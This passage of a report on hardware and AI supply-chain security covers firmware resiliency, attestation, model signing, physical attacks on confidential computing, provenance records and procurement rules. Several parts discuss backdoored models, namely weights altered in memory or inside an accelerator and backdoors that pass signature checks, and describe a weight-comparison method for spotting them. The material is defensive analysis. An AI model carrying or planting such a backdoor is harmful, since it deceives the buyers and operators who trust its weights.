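An owner also needs a way to keep unapproved firmware out and to repair a machine that fails the check. The main guideline is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published as SP 800-193 by NIST, the US standards institute. It is organised around three tasks. Protection prevents unauthorised changes, for instance by accepting only signed updates. Detection finds changes that happened anyway. Recovery restores the firmware and its important settings to a clean state.

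The firmware company AMI (American Megatrends) summarises how the guideline grades machines. In a "protected" machine, every critical device meets the rules for protection, but the machine may be unable to repair itself. In a "recoverable" machine, every critical device can detect damage and restore itself. In a "resilient" machine, every critical device meets all the rules.

According to the 2017 draft of the guideline, a server may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with their own firmware, so making the whole machine meet these rules takes a lot of work. A buyer should therefore ask which devices a supplier's claim of compliance covers.

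Attestation is mainly a way to detect changes. The core of Caliptra can detect changes to its own firmware and provides measurements for the rest of the chip, but other components handle updates and recovery. CHIPS Alliance argues that someone with physical access could easily defeat recovery wherever it was located.

If an intruder overwrote the firmware, automatic recovery could replace the altered image without relying on it. But if the supplier had put a delayed switch in the approved image, recovery would restore the switch too.

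### Extending the check to the model

A machine can pass all these checks and then load an altered model. Model signing applies the same method to the model's files. In the format that NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes, the publisher signs a manifest, which lists the model's files with the hash of each. The list includes the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. A user's software recalculates the hashes before it runs the model, and the check fails if any listed file, including the chat template, has been changed.

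Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One entry, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is about 131 gigabytes. Hashing it at two gigabytes per second would take a little over a minute, which is acceptable when a server starts but not before every answer.

The software should hash the data while loading them. If it checks the file on disk and reads it again later, someone could swap the file in between. The software can also add the manifest's hash to a TPM register, using the same formula as for firmware, so that the next attestation report covers the model too. This works only if an earlier stage has measured the loading software, because a tampered loader could record the expected hash and load different weights.

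The report would then show which weights the server loaded, but not whether they have changed since. Eclypsium's researchers changed a model's weights in memory after loading, and the trojan in the Xilinx accelerator replaced weights inside the chip.

Meta trained the Llama model in the entry, but NVIDIA published and signed the copy listed there. The signature confirms only that a customer has the file NVIDIA published. The customer still has to trust that NVIDIA received an unaltered model from Meta and made only the changes it describes. A model with a backdoor such as FloatDoor's would pass the signature check if its publisher had signed it.

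### Who vouches for what

| Statement | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine GPU or network card | The chip's maker, through a certificate issued at the factory |
| It is running approved firmware | The maker, through signed reference values |
| The host started with approved firmware | The processor maker and the server maker |
| The operating system and driver are the intended ones | The owner, or the cloud company that installed them |
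| The model is the published version | Whoever signed the manifest |
| The firmware matches its source code | Independent people who rebuild it |
| The source code contains no backdoor that an expert noticed | Independent reviewers |

One company often appears in several rows. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that NVIDIA vouches for the hardware of its network devices and supplies the reference values. NVIDIA also writes the firmware and, for GPUs, offers to run the verifier.

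Owners can run NVIDIA's verifier on their own computers instead of using its online service. That protects them if someone breaks into the service, but the verifier still relies on reference values that NVIDIA signed. It also doesn't give complete privacy, because NVIDIA records the internet addresses and unique identities of GPUs when owners use its attestation service. A government worried about location tracking, as China's regulator was with the H20, might object to such a check even if it trusted the chip.

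### Approved code can still be harmful

Attestation compares a file with its approved version and does not examine what the file does. If a supplier's signed firmware contains an instruction to alter the weights on 1 March 2028, the firmware's hash will be the same on 29 February and on 2 March, so the machine will pass on both days.

In 2020 intruders broke into the system that SolarWinds, an American company, used to build its network management software, and added a backdoor while the program was being compiled. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. A signature check would have correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds, but would not have detected the backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the backdoor waited for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers.

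Attestation can still expose many attackers, such as a factory worker who loads a different image, someone who rewrites the flash memory during shipping, or a previous customer who left altered firmware on a rented server. These attackers normally lack the supplier's signing key. If a machine passes, the main remaining risks are people who can get code approved and flaws in the checks themselves.

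### Reviewing firmware and rebuilding it

Independent reviewers can examine what approved code does. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine version 0.9 of Caliptra in August and September 2023, and other buyers can read the results in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). A review covers only the version examined, and Caliptra has since reached version 2.1. Reviewers can also miss a backdoor disguised as an ordinary mistake.

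Since 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, has run a programme in which approved laboratories review firmware and sign a short report containing its hash. An owner can compare that hash with the one in the machine's attestation report. A match shows that the machine is running the firmware the laboratory reviewed, which neither report can show alone.

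If the laboratory reviewed only the source code, somebody still has to confirm that the finished image came from that code. Reproducible builds make this possible. Developers remove everything that varies between compilations, such as dates and folder names, so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. Several people can then compile the firmware separately and compare hashes. They leave out the supplier's signature because they cannot reproduce it without the supplier's private key.

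Comparing independent builds could have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The intruders changed the code only while the company's system was compiling it, so a copy built elsewhere from the original source would have differed. The comparison would not have revealed a backdoor in the source code itself. A tampered compiler could also add the same backdoor to everyone's copy, so it is better if the people rebuilding the firmware use compilers from different origins.

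Many suppliers, including NVIDIA with its GPU firmware, do not publish their firmware's source code. As with its chip designs, NVIDIA could let a few independent laboratories review and rebuild the code in confidence. A dishonest employee at NVIDIA would then have to get a change past people outside the company.

A supplier might also sign a special image for one customer and never show it to a reviewer. A public log of every approved image makes this harder. In 2024 Apple described such a system for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger AI models. A user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in the log. To target one user with altered software, Apple would have to publish that software where any researcher could find it.

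### Flaws in firmware checks

A mistake in the code that checks a signature can make the signature worthless. In January 2025 Supermicro patched a flaw in how its BMCs checked new firmware, which NVIDIA's security researchers had found. Binarly, an American firmware security company, found a way around the patch and a related flaw in another Supermicro product. It published both findings in September 2025.

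In both cases, an attacker could prepare a firmware image that passed the signature check even though some of its code was not genuine. Binarly reported that one flaw also let an attacker bypass the BMC's root of trust. The attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, but the malicious firmware would then remain even if the owner reinstalled the operating system. Supermicro issued updates and said it knew of no attacks using the flaws. Both flaws appear to have been mistakes, and there is no evidence that anyone planted them.

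Attackers can sometimes get administrator access without logging in. Cyber Security News describes a separate flaw in American Megatrends' BMC software, disclosed in March 2025, that let a remote attacker bypass the login. That June, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were actively using. The flaw did not affect signature checks, but an attacker could have used the access it gave to exploit a mistake in them.

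### Physical attacks on attestation

Confidential computing depends on attestation, because the customer needs proof that a remote machine's protections are on. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access could forge this proof. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Patterns in the data revealed the secret keys used to sign the processor's attestation reports. The keys let them make an unprotected machine appear protected, which they also used to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing.

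A few weeks earlier, a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium had presented Battering RAM, a $50 circuit board that also fits between the processor and an older type of memory module. It did nothing during startup, so the server passed its checks. The researchers then switched it on, and it redirected protected data to memory they controlled. Someone could install such a board before delivery and activate it later. A technician who opened the server could see the board, so it is much easier to find than a trojan inside a chip.

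Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix for the October attack. NVIDIA said that physical security at the data centre reduced the risk. This is reasonable advice for a company that runs its own servers, but it is less useful to a customer who rents them, because the cloud company controls the building and confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer even from the cloud company.

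AMD took a similar position on an attack that reads data from some of its older FPGAs by shining light on the back of the chip. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* places the attack outside the chips' threat model because it requires specialised laboratory equipment and unrestricted access to the bare silicon. AMD advises customers at higher risk to use enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering.

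In November 2026 AMD announced chips with built-in protection against physical attacks. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the company's press release, describes a second piece of silicon with sensors that covers the entire back of the main chip. If someone damages or removes this second piece, the chip will not start. The chips can also detect certain power supply disturbances that attackers use to make a processor skip a security check.

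According to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026), AMD expects to supply samples of the chips in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028, so outsiders cannot yet test the protection. The chips belong to a family for edge devices, which an attacker may well have physical access to. The shield would not stop a board placed between a server's processor and its memory, because those connections run outside the chip. It also cannot detect a trojan that a foundry built into the main chip before AMD attached the shield.

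## How can a buyer trace where a part came from?

A buyer can trace a part through its provenance, the record of who made, changed and handled it. The record consists of claims by each company involved, which the companies sign in the better schemes. A signed claim is hard to forge, but a company can still lie in one, or honestly vouch for a part that somebody else has already altered.

For a network card in an AI server, the foundry vouches for the chip, the card maker for the card, the server maker for the finished machine, and the reseller for the delivery. The buyer may have dealt only with the reseller. The more claims a record depends on, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If there are ten claims and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 per cent (0.99<sup>10</sup>).

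### From the factory to the rack

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues built a trial system for checking the parts in new laptops and servers, which they describe in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST SP 1800-34, 2022). Dell, HPE, Intel and other companies supplied equipment. The system relies on a platform certificate, a signed list of a machine's parts that is tied to a secret key inside that machine.

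A Dell server goes through four steps:

1. Dell assembles the server to the customer's order and collects data on its components.
2. The server's BMC creates a private key and uses it to request a certificate. Dell's factory signs the certificate, which contains the parts list and the identities of the BMC and the TPM, and stores it in the BMC.
3. When the server arrives, the buyer runs a checking tool that needs no internet connection. The tool verifies Dell's signature and sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer. If either check fails, it stops. Otherwise it compares the parts now in the server with the list.
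4. The owner repeats the comparison while the server is in use.

Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping a new machine on an isolated network until it passes its initial checks. On the laptops in their trial, management software ran the later checks and alerted staff to any failure.

Several parties sign sections of this record. The TPM's maker, such as Infineon or Nuvoton, signs a certificate for the key built into that chip. The computer's maker signs the parts list. If the owner later adds memory, the new part will cause a mismatch at every check, so the owner can sign a "delta" certificate that records the change and refers to the original. A dishonest technician with access to the owner's signing key could therefore approve a malicious part. For its servers, Dell instead has its own technicians record the change, and Dell signs the new list.

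### A swapped network card

If someone replaces the server's network card during shipping, the substitute will normally have a different serial number. The tool then reports a mismatch and records both the expected card and the installed one. The buyer still has to find out why the card was changed, because a repairer may have replaced a faulty card and forgotten to record the change.

An attacker might give a substitute part the original's serial number. An ordinary card only reports its number, so comparing serial numbers would not reveal the swap. A part with its own secret key is much harder to imitate. In the NIST trial, each Seagate hard drive used such a key to sign a new challenge, then signed a report of its firmware.

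| What happened to the card | Result of comparing parts | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced it with another card | Mismatch | – |
| Someone replaced it and copied the serial number | Match | A challenge to the original card's secret key |
| Someone changed its firmware | Match | Attestation of the firmware |
| Someone altered its circuits at the foundry | Match | Imaging the chip |
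| Someone swapped it before the factory made the list | Match, because the list describes the substitute | The card maker's own records |

An altered card with a valid identity therefore passes. The comparison also relies on firmware to report the parts correctly, so a tampered BMC could still report the original card after someone has removed it.

The list may also leave out important parts. Diamond and colleagues list the processor, memory modules, drives, power supplies and network devices among the parts that Intel's laptop tool scans, but they don't list GPUs. Anyone buying an AI server should ask whether the certificate identifies each accelerator.

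### Hardware, software and AI bills of materials

A platform certificate describes one machine. A bill of materials usually describes a product, so every unit of the same version shares it.

| | What it lists | How deep it usually goes | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware bill of materials | Boards, chips and other components, with their makers and part numbers | To the packaged chip, seldom to the licensed circuit blocks inside it | Open a sample machine and compare the parts |
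| Software bill of materials | Programs and libraries, with suppliers, versions and dependencies | To the libraries the program uses directly, sometimes to the libraries those use | Scan the finished software, or rebuild it from source code |
| AI bill of materials | The model, the model it was based on, training data and software | To named datasets, seldom to single documents | Compare the weights' hash, and compare the weights with the declared base model |

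Lists of software components are the most mature. Owners mainly use them to find machines that contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The US Commerce Department published minimum contents for these lists in 2021, and CISA published a framework for hardware lists in 2023. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets.

Training data is the hardest entry to verify. A buyer with the weights can confirm that a model resembles its declared base, but cannot normally confirm that the supplier used only the listed data, and a few poisoned examples would not appear on the list.

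Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, advise buyers to ask for a model's declared base, the changes made to it and evidence of any audit. They also recommend comparing the weights with those of the base. A simple version of this calculates, for each neuron i,

r<sub>i</sub> = ‖w<sub>i</sub>′ − w<sub>i</sub>‖ / ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖

where w<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's list of weights in the base model, w<sub>i</sub>′ is the same list in the delivered model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. Ordinary retraining changes many neurons slightly. The backdoors that Zeng and colleagues study change a few neurons a lot, so those few would have unusually large values of r<sub>i</sub>. A backdoor that an attacker spread over many weights would be harder to pick out, and the comparison is useless if the base model already contained it.

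A bill of materials can be completely accurate even if the product has been tampered with. A supplier that used the HAMLOCK attack could list the correct chip and model, because the bill doesn't record what the chip's circuits or the model's weights do.

### Identity from manufacturing variation

Serial numbers are easy to copy, and a thief may be able to extract a stored key. Some chips instead derive their identity from tiny differences between transistors that the factory cannot control. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

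One common way to identify a chip uses its ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Most cells settle at the same value nearly every time, because one of their transistors is slightly stronger than its partner. The pattern across many cells therefore works like a fingerprint for the chip.

The maker records the pattern once, and the buyer later counts how many bits differ from that record. With 256 cells, the same chip might differ in about 13 bits (5 per cent) because some cells are nearly balanced, while a different chip would differ in about 128 (half). If the buyer accepts only chips with fewer than 64 differences, the chance that an unrelated chip passes is less than one in a trillion, assuming the cells are independent. Heat and age change some bits, so a chip that turns its pattern into a secret key needs error correction.

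This makes it hard to pass off one chip as another, but "unclonable" is too strong. In 2013 researchers in Berlin used a focused ion beam to edit one chip until its memory started up in the same pattern as another's. Other PUFs respond to many different challenges, and researchers have trained software on recorded responses until it could predict new ones.

More importantly for a buyer, a PUF identifies a chip but does not show whether anyone has tampered with it. If a foundry adds a trojan before the maker records the pattern, the tampered chip will match that record and pass every later check against it. The pattern also belongs to one chip, so it does not protect the firmware or the rest of the board.

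### Purchasing rules in late 2026

Governments require suppliers to answer some of these questions as a condition of sale. Some rules cover a supplier's nationality, some cover its security practices, and some cover both.

| Rule | Scope | Dates | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act (US) | Federal purchases of electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese firms | From 23 December 2027 | Equipment already in use, and spare parts for it |
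| Trusted supplier accreditation (US Defense Department) | Mainly chips made to order for military systems | Since the 2000s | Ordinary commercial chips |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting of exploited flaws and serious incidents from 11 September 2026, other main duties from 11 December 2027 | Cars, medical devices, and products made only for defence or national security |
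| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium and large organisations in critical sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Most small firms, and public bodies that work mainly on defence or national security |
| Cybersecurity Review Measures (China) | Operators of critical infrastructure whose purchases may affect national security | Current version since 15 February 2022 | Most purchases by other companies |

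The American accreditation programme examines the companies that design, make, package and test chips, but standard data-centre GPUs fall outside its main purpose.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to take care when they choose components from other firms, and to keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the components they use directly. They must show this list to the authorities on request but need not publish it, so a buyer may have to ask for it in the contract. NIS2 requires organisations, as buyers, to consider the weaknesses and security practices of their direct suppliers. Neither law bans suppliers from a particular country. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers partly on the basis of their home country.

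Under China's review rules, officials consider whether a product could let someone control or disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether politics or trade disputes could interrupt its supply. The rules cover high-performance computers and servers, among other products. In May 2023 the regulator announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products, but published no technical evidence. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had also told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

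### What Section 5949 would require

The American ban names three Chinese companies, the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates. Officials can add firms they find are owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The FAR Council, which writes purchasing rules for US federal agencies, explains how the ban would work in *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). It published this proposal in February 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. Under the proposal, agencies could not buy electronics containing the named firms' chips, even in very small purchases. For critical systems, such as those used in intelligence and weapons, the ban would also cover equipment that uses a product containing a banned chip. For example, an agency could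 not buy a ground station that controls a drone if the drone contained one of these chips.

Until 23 December 2028, the proposal would exempt commercial products that have no alternative. Agency heads could also grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The proposal would exempt most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, but not computing or telecommunications services, so a cloud company that rents AI servers to an agency would have to consider the chips inside them.

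Sellers would certify their own compliance after a "reasonable inquiry". They could search suppliers' websites or use tracing tools, and ask their suppliers if that left doubts. Anyone who found or suspected a banned chip after winning a contract would have 72 hours to report it, although the law allows up to 60 days. The FAR Council considered requiring hardware bills of materials but decided against it for now, because of the cost and how widely the electronics industry currently uses them. It expects penalties to deter false certification.

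The council estimates the cost to business and government at about $1.9 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Its paperwork estimates come to about 12 hours a year for each main contractor and four for each subcontractor, which is enough time to collect suppliers' statements but not to inspect hardware.

According to the National Law Review, companies that design chips with American technology and buy from SMIC, or from a firm that officials have designated, would also have to warn their other customers. Buying only from CXMT or YMTC would not seem to trigger this duty unless officials designated them too.

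### The dispute over choosing suppliers by country

Supporters of such bans argue that a government can compel the companies under its control to cooperate. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a foreign buyer can do little to discover or challenge a secret order. The FAR Council adds that chip production offers many chances to insert hardware backdoors and malicious firmware, and that these become much harder to find once the chip is inside a product. If so, it makes sense to exclude a risky supplier before delivery instead of relying on tests.

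The argument became more pressing in 2026, when a worldwide memory shortage made Chinese chips attractive. Lee (2026), in *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory*, cites industry sources saying that CXMT's orders extended to the end of 2027. In August, TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* reported that HP, Asus and Acer were using small volumes of CXMT memory in a few laptops sold outside the United States. Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, reports that members of Congress called the chips an "unacceptable risk" and demanded that the Commerce Secretary ban imports and ask allies to do the same, a much wider measure than Section 5949.

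There seems to be no public evidence that any of the three named firms has tampered with a chip. The case against them rests on what the Chinese government could make them do, which is a reasonable concern with some historical support. For decades the CIA secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG, at first together with West German intelligence, and sold weakened encryption machines to other governments. But many customers trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral, which shows that a supplier's nationality can mislead. China can also apply the same reasoning to American suppliers, as it did when it raised questions about NVIDIA's H20.

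Many objections concern cost and supply. The Professional Services Council, which represents companies that sell to the US government, argues that the proposed rule is too broad and that domestic chip production is growing too slowly to meet the deadline (PSC, 2026). Williams (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, writes that American buyers of ordinary memory must weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations.

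A ban can also make buyers depend on fewer companies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's main computer memory. If a government excludes other makers, an insider at one of these three can reach a larger share of that government's machines. Excluding them also makes it harder to find independent hardware for replaying a model's answers and comparing the results.

Any scheme that sorts suppliers into trusted and untrusted is vulnerable to insiders at the trusted ones. Outside attackers can also use a trusted supplier, as they did in the SolarWinds attack, which went through an American company with government customers. A rogue employee in a friendly country may be easier to prosecute than one in China, but the buyer still has to discover the tampering first. Excluding a country reduces the risk from its government but does little to stop other attackers, so it cannot replace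 inspection.

### Evidence that provenance schemes catch tampering

Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for provenance checks against real attackers. The NIST trial comes closest to a test, but its component swaps were simulated. The team gave Intel's tool the parts file for a different machine, then the wrong platform certificate, and both checks correctly failed. To test another tool, they changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the monitoring system detected the change. These results show that the software reports a mismatch when it receives one, but nobody tried to copy a serial number or deceive the firmware. Diamond and colleagues state that the trial was not a "red-team exercise", meaning a test in which specialists play the attacker.

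Buyers who lack reliable records can end up with counterfeit parts. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported on 16 military-grade electronic parts that it had bought through internet trading platforms under a false company name. None was genuine, and sellers supplied parts to match part numbers that the investigators had invented. Checking with the supposed manufacturer would have exposed the invented numbers. This was a small sample of risky purchases, so it does not show how common fakes are in ordinary supply chains. The parts were also fraudulent rather than sabotaged.

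The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that more detailed records would help (SIA, 2024). It objected to an earlier idea of making sellers identify the companies and factories behind every chip, arguing that this would give the government no more assurance than certification because sellers rely on their suppliers' word in both cases. It also noted that more than 120 countries take part in chip production and that an electric car typically contains about 1,300 chips.

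The association's members would pay much of the cost, but its main argument holds if nobody checks the records. The argument is weaker when a buyer can compare a signed record with the machine, as in the NIST trial. Naming the factory also gives an auditor a place to inspect.

Detailed records also help after someone discovers tampering. Intel's files can include the batch, lot and serial numbers of a machine's components. If an inspector opened one chip and found a trojan, an owner with thousands of servers could use those numbers to find the machines with chips from the same batch and switch those off first.
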